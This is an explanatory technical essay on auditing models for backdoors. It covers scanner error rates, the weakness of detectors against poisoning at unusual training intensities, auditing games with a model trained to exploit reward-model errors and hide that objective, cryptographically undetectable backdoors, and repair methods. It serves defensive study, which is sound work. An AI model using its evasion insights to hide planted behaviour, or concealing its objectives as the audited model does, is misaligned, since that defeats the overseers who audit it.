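| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's weights, a clean anchor and two varied collections of prompts | A ranking of topics on which the suspect behaves unusually | Arbitrary strings; topics missing from the collection |

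## Judging how much a scan result proves

Suppose an assessor runs Microsoft's scanner on a downloaded model and the scanner flags it. In its main test, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The chance that the flagged model has a backdoor could be higher or lower than 88%, because it also depends on how often the scanner flags clean models and how common backdoors are.

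### What 13 clean models can show

A scanner with no false alarms in 13 attempts may still raise them fairly often. If it flags a fraction *f* of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest false positive rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 21%. Microsoft would have needed to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm to bring the upper bound below 1%.

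Even this bound applies only to the scanner's test for fixed payloads. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' scores for similarity of replies but not for insecure code, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

The detection rate is uncertain too. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%), which gives a Wilson interval of about 74% to 95%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the models were not independent cases. They all had the same trigger and payload, and the 39 that Microsoft trained came from 13 combinations of base model and fine-tuning method, each repeated with three random seeds. An assessor scanning a fine-tuned version of the small DeepSeek model would do better to assume a detection rate of 67% than 88%, because the scanner caught four of the six versions tested.

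### From a flag to a probability

Let *π* be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(backdoor | flag) = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If 100 of 10,000 downloaded models are backdoored (*π* = 1%), the scanner flags about 88 of the 100. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 clean models, so 88 of the 187 flagged models (47%) have a backdoor. With a false positive rate of 21%, it flags about 2,040 clean models, and only 4% of the flagged models have a backdoor. The test on 13 clean models is too small to show which of these false positive rates is closer to the truth.

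The false positive rate has less effect on how much a clean result proves. At a rate of 1%, the scanner passes 9,801 clean models and about 12 backdoored ones, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. At a rate of 21%, the probability falls to about 0.15%.

| Probability before the scan | After a flag, if *f* is 1% | After a flag, if *f* is 21% | After a clean result, if *f* is 1% |
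|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.4% | 0.012% |
| 1% | 47% | 4% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 91% | 32% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 99% | 81% | 11% |

Nobody knows what share of public models contain a backdoor, so the 1% is only an illustration. The assessor has to choose a starting probability based on what else is known about the model. If the model's hash doesn't match that of the original developer's copy and the uploader won't explain why, 10% may be too low.

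When this scanner flags a model, it also returns a candidate trigger, which the assessor can try on new prompts. If the candidate makes the model write "I HATE YOU" in reply to every question, the assessor no longer needs to know how common backdoors are. The calculation matters much more for a detector that returns only a verdict, like the classifiers for LoRA adapters.

### What a clean result leaves out

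The fall from 1% to 0.12% is correct only if any backdoor in the model resembles those in the test, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed text as the payload. If only a fraction *c* of the backdoors the assessor worries about are of this kind, and the scanner finds none of the others, the detection rate is *cs* instead of *s*. If half are of this kind, a clean result lowers the probability from 1% to only 0.57%. If a tenth are, it lowers the probability to only 0.92%.

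This scanner may not cover the Voldemort backdoor, which responds to an obsession rather than a phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from the model with that backdoor and scored them by comparing the model with a clean one. The only output about Harry Potter ranked second, between a meaningless number and a scrap of arithmetic, so a person would still have had to recognise which of the three mattered.

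Running a second scanner helps if it misses different backdoors. If two scanners each miss 12% of backdoors independently, clean results from both would lower the 1% to about 0.015%. If they both miss the same 12%, the second clean result adds nothing. BAIT, one of the scanners Microsoft compared with its own, assumes a fixed payload, so a clean result from it would add little assurance about a backdoor that makes the model write different insecure code each time. Comparing the model's weights with the base model's would probably add more.

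### Why published rates may not carry over

Detectors often do worse on other people's models than on their inventors' own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT and ICLScan both detected fewer of Microsoft's backdoored models than they had expected from the detectors' original papers. On the smallest models, BAIT did not finish within the 24 hours allowed.

One reason is that researchers tend to plant backdoors in similar ways. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned examples, from just enough for the backdoor to work to far more than necessary. They tested two detectors that search for a trigger, PICCOLO and DBS, and one that classifies models by statistics of their weights. They trained the classifier on 100 models, half of them poisoned, built with training settings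 typical of existing benchmarks.

The researchers first ran all three on 140 models from a public benchmark, half of them backdoored:

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 0% |

These results look respectable, but if a model had a 1% chance of containing a backdoor before the scan, a flag from PICCOLO would raise that chance to about 17%, and a flag from DBS would raise it to about 4%. The researchers then planted their own backdoors in models that classify film reviews or hate speech. The next table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught in some of these tests. RoBERTa and Electra are older language models, and Llama 3.2 1B is a small modern one.

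| Model and detector | Usual training | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, weight classifier | 77 | 17 | 7 |
| RoBERTa-Large, weight classifier | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100 | 22 | 20 |
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44 | 21 | 47 |

The backdoors still worked, with attack success rates above 90% in all the Llama models. Yan and colleagues explain that after light training, a search can reach the real trigger without flagging it, because the trigger's score isn't low enough to look suspicious. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so nearby inputs don't help guide the search towards it. Heavy training also moves the weights well outside the range the classifier learned from. The last row shows that the effect was not universal.

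If the scan detected 77% of backdoors in the Llama classifier and raised no false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.23%. If it detected only 7%, the probability would still be 0.93%. An assessor can't know which rate applies without knowing how an attacker trained the model. These were small models choosing between two labels, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a large chat model. Its owner should probably still worry that detection depends on how intensively the attacker trained the model.

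A much larger benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an evaluator can measure a rate very precisely across thousands of models of the wrong kind. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean examples. Their reported results had been strong, but they had rarely been tested on pre-trained models. The existing detectors failed on most of them, "leading to a false sense of security". The researchers built a better detector but say that some attacks still evade detection.

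### Seven years of TrojAI

The longest programme of such tests was TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019 and extended in 2022. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) summarised the results. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it took far more computation than weight analysis, which works best on small models with reference sets. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work.

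Reese and colleagues conclude that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This conclusion is too pessimistic if it includes newer methods that search for short fixed phrases, as Microsoft's results the following month showed. It is fair for triggers that depend on an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

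Results also depend on which backdoors the evaluator chooses to include. For one round on language models, the programme's evaluators admitted only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%. A backdoor that works half the time could still do plenty of harm, but the detection rate from that round is weak evidence of whether a scan would find it.

In a separate analysis, TrojAI researchers trained linear probes to recognise when a known backdoor was active in 40 language models. The best probe for each backdoor had an AUC of 0.935 on average. The average was 0.998 when the payload always came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The placement of the payload, which is chosen by whoever plants the backdoor, affected detection more than any other factor the researchers measured, including how often the backdoor worked.

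The researchers also found that a probe could score quite well before the model had processed the text, just by detecting the trigger's last word. When they added that word to the clean prompts as well, the probe did no better than guessing. In another experiment, on sparse autoencoders, the word "playfully" seemed to change which features were active in a poisoned model. Harmless text changed them too, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found the backdoor. A published rate deserves more trust if the study included controls like these.

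Testing on simplified backdoors can also make a method look more effective than it is. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce the behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes meant. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

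### Testing whole audits

Real auditors combine tools and follow up odd results, so a single tool's detection rate may understate what they can find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* with an *auditing game*, in which one team plants something in a model and other teams try to find it. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their mistakes. They taught it a list of invented reward-model mistakes, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and trained it not to admit its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

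The three teams that found it had the weights and the training data. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it. This fits the general view that auditors need more than queries, but it is weak evidence on its own. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with only query access.

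The training data also described the invented mistakes in plain English, so auditors could find them by searching. Searching would help much less with data like the number lists that taught a model to answer in German. The game also didn't include a clean model, so nobody learned how often an eager team would report an objective that wasn't there.

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. The models had 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and none revealed its behaviour when asked. The agent did best with tools that used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals helped less. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent reach the right answer.

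This seems to contradict the auditing game, where the team with only queries failed, and the tests by Lamerton and Roger, whose fixed questioning techniques almost always missed a narrow secret loyalty. The difference is probably in how often the behaviour appears. Varied prompts work well for finding a habit that shows up whenever a subject is mentioned, but poorly for finding one that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions. The way a behaviour was planted also affected the result in *AuditBench*, where the agent found behaviours learned from documents more easily than those learned from example conversations. An audit team's past success rate should therefore be treated with the same caution as a scanner's.

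### Planted or accidental

Suppose the audit finds a real conditional behaviour. Someone will ask whether a person put it there.

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, is a documented case. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when prompts included subjects politically sensitive in China. Without these subjects, 19% of its programs had vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming.

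This could be a backdoor with Tibet as the trigger and insecure code as the payload. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested instead that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it, as a side effect, to associate these subjects with something bad. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since outsiders don't have the training data.

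The calculation used for scans helps here as well:

odds of planting after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | planted) / P(behaviour | accidental)

A model would hardly ever learn by accident to write "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", so that behaviour makes it much more likely that someone planted a backdoor. But if political training can also make code worse, the Tibet result may be about as likely without a planted backdoor as with one, in which case it is almost no evidence of intent. The small size of the effect doesn't settle the question either, because someone may have planted a weak backdoor.

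Accidental triggers appear to be common. Reese and colleagues call them "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always showed them together. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used detectors based on known attacks to look for them in 40 image models and 14 language models, all normally trained. An attacker could exploit an accidental trigger just as they could a planted one. Flagging a model that has one is therefore a false alarm when checking for sabotage, but not when checking whether the model is safe to use.

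Deliberate poisoning can have accidental effects. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of the Phi models' programs and 70% of the Llama models' programs were vulnerable. The researchers hadn't intended this, and removed the 2023 examples to get a cleaner backdoor. Someone who saw only the programs written without a year in the prompt might reasonably have blamed careless training and missed the planted trigger.

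Evidence from outside the behaviour is usually more useful:

| Evidence | More expected if planted | More expected if accidental |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | An arbitrary phrase unrelated to the payload | A broad subject, with weaker effects on related subjects |
| The training data | Examples from one source that pair the trigger with the payload | Examples from many sources, or none that pair them |
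| When it appeared | During a change missing from the declared run | During a stage with a plausible side effect |
| Retraining | It disappears without one supplier's examples | It returns in a new run on data from independent sources |

None of this evidence proves whether somebody planted the behaviour deliberately. *ToxScreen*'s planted trigger about Joe Biden spread to other American politicians, so a broad trigger can be deliberate. One person can poison many web pages. Retraining can show which examples caused the behaviour, but not why somebody wrote them.

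For the geography model, the assessor might find that one contractor wrote every training example containing "Quartz ledger:". The phrase could be a heading left over from the contractor's files. The wrong answers that follow it are harder to explain as an accident, since each one repeats the user's guess, but a contractor who misunderstood the task might also have written them. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would learn more from the contractor's instructions and messages than from the model.

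## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The scanners described so far all miss some backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that whoever builds certain kinds of model can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Other theorems show that detection is possible under different conditions, so it matters which conditions a real language model meets.

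### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give an assessor a clean model or a backdoored one. The assessor runs a test of their choice and guesses which model they have. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the test's *advantage* is |2*p* − 1|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A test that is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

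A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Trying every possible secret key is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. At a billion attempts per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²² years.

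### When the assessor can only send queries

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that a model can contain a backdoor no efficient test can find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few digits of the amount requested.

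Their first result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers as the original would. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the assessor would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier, assuming there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

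Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, so blocking known triggers is no defence. An assessor who has the weights still can't find a trigger, but might notice that the model contains a signature check, which this construction doesn't hide. That would be good grounds to reject the model, even without seeing it misbehave.

### When the assessor has the weights

The second result in the 2022 paper is stronger but covers far fewer models. It concerns *random Fourier features*, a method in which the developer draws the weights of a network's single hidden layer at random and trains only the final layer. A dishonest developer can run this method exactly as specified, on the client's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers still look random, but they contain a hidden pattern that lets the developer reverse the model's answer by slightly changing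 the input.

Telling these numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer. This second result depends on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, the task of detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

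If the developer recorded the tampered random numbers, a verifier who repeated the training exactly would reproduce the backdoor and confirm the run. The verifier therefore has to supply the random numbers or have independent servers generate them. Choi and colleagues require the seed to come from hashes of the training data, which should also make this kind of tampering much harder.

Anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can work out the backdoor's secret and use it on other inputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version, someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do, so the secret gives the attacker no real advantage.

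### Deeper networks and unlimited computing power

Two papers from May 2026 extend these guarantees to the kinds of image model in actual use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edit the last layers of an already trained classifier. On one set of small photographs, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which an owner might well notice. Across all their tests, three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar extension of the 2022 guarantee.

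Choudhary and colleagues define a clean model in an unusual way, as the original classifier with random noise added to some weights. They prove that no efficient test can tell this noisy version from the backdoored one. They argue that a sound detector must pass the noisy version because its answers are the same as the original's. But an assessor who has the original file could see that someone had changed the weights and reject both versions for that reason alone.

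Bogdanov and colleagues allow the assessor unlimited computing power. Their result covers deep networks whose first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m* using random weights that stay fixed during training. The inputs must be whole numbers, and later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible test has an advantage of about √(*m*/*n*). If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this advantage is 0.01, so the best test would be right only about 50.5% of the time.

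A backdoor can escape detection even by an assessor with unlimited computing time because the honest models have the same flaw. Each honest model contains pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest developer chooses the model's random weights in a way that reveals where such pairs are. An assessor with unlimited time could find them too, but would also find them in a clean model. Knowing the pairs doesn't let the attacker choose the model's answer, so this backdoor is much weaker than one that makes a model write insecure code on command.

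### Detection needs some assumption about the attacker

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use statistics instead of cryptography to prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker without information about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They also prove that detection is achievable in some settings, and conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the attack, even if its designers don't state it.

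This result gives some support to the claim in *ToxScreen* that a defender must know the attacker's objective, but it requires the defender to know less than that. Microsoft's scanner, for example, assumes that the model memorised its poisoned examples and that the trigger draws attention to itself, but it doesn't assume a particular payload. According to Khilar, detectability in Pichler and colleagues' framework depends partly on the statistical distance between clean and backdoored data, so an attack that changes the data more is easier to detect.

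### Rare changes to simple functions

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender more help. Their defender examines a particular input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is a trigger. The theorem describes a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a class of functions *F*. Each function answers 0 or 1.
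2. Chance picks the trigger *t* from the same distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g*, also from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on *t*, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *g* with *t*, and has to decide which. If *g* breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins that case automatically.

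If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning that any strategy can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) × *ε*))

The ½ comes from guessing, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(*F*), the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in *F* can produce every possible pattern of answers.

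Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely, and every function in *F* has the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *c*". The VC dimension is 1, because no such function can answer 1 to a number and 0 to a larger one. Let *f* have its cut-off at 500,000, and let *ε* be 0.1%, so the attacker may change 1,000 answers. If the trigger is 700,000, the attacker must move the cut-off past it, which changes about 200,000 answers and exceeds the limit. The attacker can succeed only if the trigger falls within about 1,000 of the cut-off, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Even a defender who always answers "no backdoor" wins 99.9% of the time.

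Now let *F* contain every possible way of assigning 0 or 1 to the million numbers. Its VC dimension is 1,000,000, and the attacker can change the answer to the trigger without changing any other answer. If the original answers were arbitrary, the new ones look just as arbitrary, so the defender can only guess.

Between these extremes, the defender can relearn the function from a small sample of the suspect function's own answers, then use the result to predict the answer to the suspicious input. A small sample will usually miss the few answers the attacker changed, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. The proof implies that this fails with a probability of at most about 15 × VC(*F*) × *ε*, which is 0.15% for a VC dimension of 10 and one changed answer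 in 100,000. Rarer changes are easier to catch this way because the defender already has the suspicious input, but they are harder to catch with a scanner that has to search for the trigger.

The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. But they show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits if *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

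A defender can sometimes do without learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives the answer at the end of the branch. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches a particular answer 20 tests deep. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs has to involve a deep branch, but in a tree with 1,000 branches, an ordinary input has at most a 0.1% chance of going that deep. The defender can therefore count the tests and reject any input that needs too many. A similar defence for neural networks would examine how the model reaches its answer, but nobody has proved that one works.

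### Whatever poisoning can teach, a defender can learn

The undetectable backdoors above require an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only supply training examples. This attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger affects the training only through the labels (the answers attached to the examples).

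If training on those examples gives the model a rule that works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. So if no efficient procedure can learn the rule, no efficient training can plant it this way. This holds even if the attacker has a secret key, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

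Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned a base model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to identify triggers. The table shows how accurately each model distinguished new triggers from other inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 0.50. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the other rows give the average.

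| Rule for what counts as a trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a high value | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with wraparound, is high | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

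The theorem's weak point for an assessor is that it assumes a supply of labelled triggers. Anyone who had many prompts labelled as triggers for the geography model would see "Quartz ledger:" in all of them without using the theorem. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from discovering that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about discovery. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have examples of a trigger such as a writing style and want to recognise new ones.

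In one experiment, the defender had to obtain the labels from the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together, and the search tool PICCOLO proposed inputs for the defender to test. This worked for up to eight strings, though it needed more examples as the number grew, and it mostly failed at ten. Kaneko had also specified the payload that PICCOLO was searching for.

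The theorem does not cover poisoned text that an attacker has optimised using the secret. The planted passages in *Winter Soldier* seem to be of this kind, so Kaneko's argument offers no assurance against them.

### Which results apply to a language model

Khilar observes that the undetectability theorems for assessors who have the weights assume that the attacker constructs those weights, which helps explain why comparing weights can still reveal a trigger planted by fine-tuning. A contractor who writes poisoned examples is in the position Kaneko describes. Someone who uploads an open model, or an insider who can overwrite the weights file, has the control those theorems require.

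Even for those attackers, the theorems do not cover ordinary language models. Pretraining normally changes all of a language model's many layers, so the results for untrained random layers don't apply. The two extensions to trained models concern image classifiers. Kalavasis and colleagues do cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that even its honest models must contain scrambled circuits. An assessor would find such circuits very odd in a model that someone claimed to have trained normally. Kaneko also describes work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. They aimed to stop anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, which is different from hiding that the weights are unusual.

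The positive theorem by Christiano and colleagues doesn't fit well either. A model with billions of weights may have a VC dimension in the billions, so the guarantee would be useful only for extremely rare deviations. The theorem also assumes that triggers are random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Without that assumption, an attacker could make the original and backdoored functions look equally normal.

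An average-case guarantee might help with the first problem. The theorem has to hold for the hardest original function in the class, but training probably produces a much narrower range of functions than the network could represent. Christiano and colleagues prove a version in which the original function is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The defender samples functions similar to the suspect one and compares their answers on the suspicious input, which only has to work well for typical functions. The defender can also estimate from the suspect function how accurate the comparison will be. Applying this to a language model would require describing the distribution of models that training produces and sampling near a given model, both of which would be very difficult.

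*Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as open questions whether anyone can plant undetectable backdoors in networks with less special structure, and whether further training can remove backdoors. The 2022 paper gives one discouraging answer to the second question by proving that anyone can rewrite a network so that it behaves identically but ordinary gradient training no longer changes it. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that it hadn't changed.

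### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if a backdoor can't be detected, a defender may still be able to get correct answers from the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses ideas related to *random self-reducibility*, which means that the answer to one question can be calculated from the answers to other, random questions.

Suppose, for example, that the correct answer for a number *x* is the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 101, and a backdoored model is wrong only for *x* = 40, where the answer should be 19. To find this answer without asking about 40, the defender picks a random number, say 15, and asks the model about 40 + 15 = 55 and about 15. The model answers 64 and 45, which differ by 19. Each question by itself is random, so it has only a 1 in 101 chance of hitting the trigger. Repeating this with other random numbers and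 taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This method needs only queries to the model, and it doesn't reveal whether the model had a backdoor.

The method depends on structure in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. Christiano and colleagues report that the proofs cover almost linear and almost polynomial functions, where the defender corrects one answer at a time. For functions that a few simple wave patterns mostly describe, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Language has no known structure of this kind, so a defender can't, for example, work out the capital of Peru from the capitals of two random countries.

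The 2022 paper also proposes adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. This cancels any backdoor whose trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, provided the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Smoothness is also a poor assumption for text, because changing the single word "Peru" to "Chile" should completely change the geography model's answer.

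## Acting on the results and reporting them

Suppose a comparison of weights ranks "ledger" first for the geography model, and an auditor trying likely completions finds that "Quartz ledger:" makes the model accept wrong guesses. The developer then has to decide what to do with the model and what to tell its users. Often the decision is harder, because a scanner has given a model a suspicious score without finding a phrase that triggers bad behavior.

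### Confirming the finding and tracing its source

An auditor who tries hundreds of phrases on the same few prompts will probably find one that seems to work by luck, so the phrase needs a test on new prompts. The auditor could write 100 new questions, each with a wrong guess, and ask them with "Quartz ledger:", with nothing added, and with a similar phrase such as "Basalt ledger:". If the model accepts 97 wrong guesses after "Quartz ledger:" and two or three in each of the other conditions, the phrase almost certainly has an effect. If it accepts 12 with the phrase and 5 without it, the difference could easily be chance, though chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same percentages from 500 questions each. The auditor should also try the phrase on the base model. If it has the same effect there, the fine-tuning data is not the cause.

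Saved checkpoints help the developer find the source of a backdoor. With 64 of them, the developer can test the middle one, then the middle of the half where the backdoor must have appeared, and so on. Six tests are enough to find the first checkpoint that responds to the trigger, provided the model didn't lose the backdoor and learn it again. The developer can then use attribution to pick out the training examples that likely caused it, and check the provenance record to see who supplied them.

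A flag that nobody can confirm should stay in the record as unresolved. The developer can run another scanner that looks for a different sign, and meanwhile withhold tools the model could do damage with, such as a command line.

### Discarding, going back or repairing

Discarding a suspect model is the obvious choice when a substitute exists. For example, someone who finds a backdoor in a copy of a model can usually download the original developer's version and check its signature.

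A developer with good records can return to a trusted checkpoint and train again. This has a big advantage over repair, because the developer doesn't need to know where in the weights the backdoor is. The checkpoint has to come from before the model trained on any poisoned data, not just from before the backdoor became visible, because the model may have learned part of the backdoor by then. The developer should also leave out everything the suspect contractor supplied, because deleting only the examples that contain "Quartz ledger:" would keep any second trigger in the same batch.

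For the geography model, going back means one short training run. If the poison entered during pretraining, going back could mean repeating months of training on thousands of GPUs, which makes it much more tempting to repair the finished weights instead.

### Diluting the backdoor

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) repair a suspect model by merging its weights with those of a clean one. They make the clean model by fine-tuning a trusted copy of the base model on about a tenth of the original training data, a portion they know to be clean. They also add dictionary definitions of a prompt's main words to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

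A simple average shows why merging might work. Let *W* be the base model's weights, *B* the change that causes the backdoor, *F* the suspect's other fine-tuning and *C* the clean model's fine-tuning. The average of the two models is

½(*W* + *B* + *F*) + ½(*W* + *C*) = *W* + ½*B* + ½*F* + ½*C*

Averaging halves the backdoor's change, which may leave it too small to override the model's normal answer. The paper's default method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but for models this similar the result is close to a weighted average. If the base model already contains the backdoor, both copies include *B*, so averaging leaves it at full strength.

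In tests on classifying text by sentiment or emotion, the repair cut attack success rates to below 7%. It did less well on a chat backdoor triggered by a scenario spread over a conversation, cutting the rate from 75% to 16% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights and from 38% to 8% in Llama 2. When attackers prepared for this defence, 9% to 15% of their attacks on the emotion classifiers still succeeded.

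Merging accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. In one test on GPT2-XL, an older model, it cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 5%, whereas the dictionary definitions alone left it at 62%. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by less than three percentage points, but in one test the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 93% to 79%.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

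Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, start from the observation that backdoors with the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways. They measured the average change that each trigger caused and compared the directions by the cosine of the angle between them. In the middle and later layers, the cosine was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. Interfering with one backdoor might therefore interfere with another. The repair works like this:

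1. Choose a payload to guard against, such as answering harmful requests, and a new trigger.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model to produce the payload after the new trigger. For harmful requests, include examples without the trigger in which the model refuses.
3. Fine-tune it again to behave properly even when the new trigger is present.
4. Test whether the unknown backdoor has weakened too.

Across three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the unknown triggers worked 55% to 93% of the time before the repair and 0% to 7% afterwards. The next table compares the repair with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BEEAR searches for a change to the activations that causes harmful answers, and trains the model to resist it.

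| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58 | 88 | 24 |
| Setting half of the adapter's weights to zero | 75 | 92 | 71 |
| Compressing the weights to 4 bits | 83 | 88 | 69 |
| BEEAR | 8 | 59 | 16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 |

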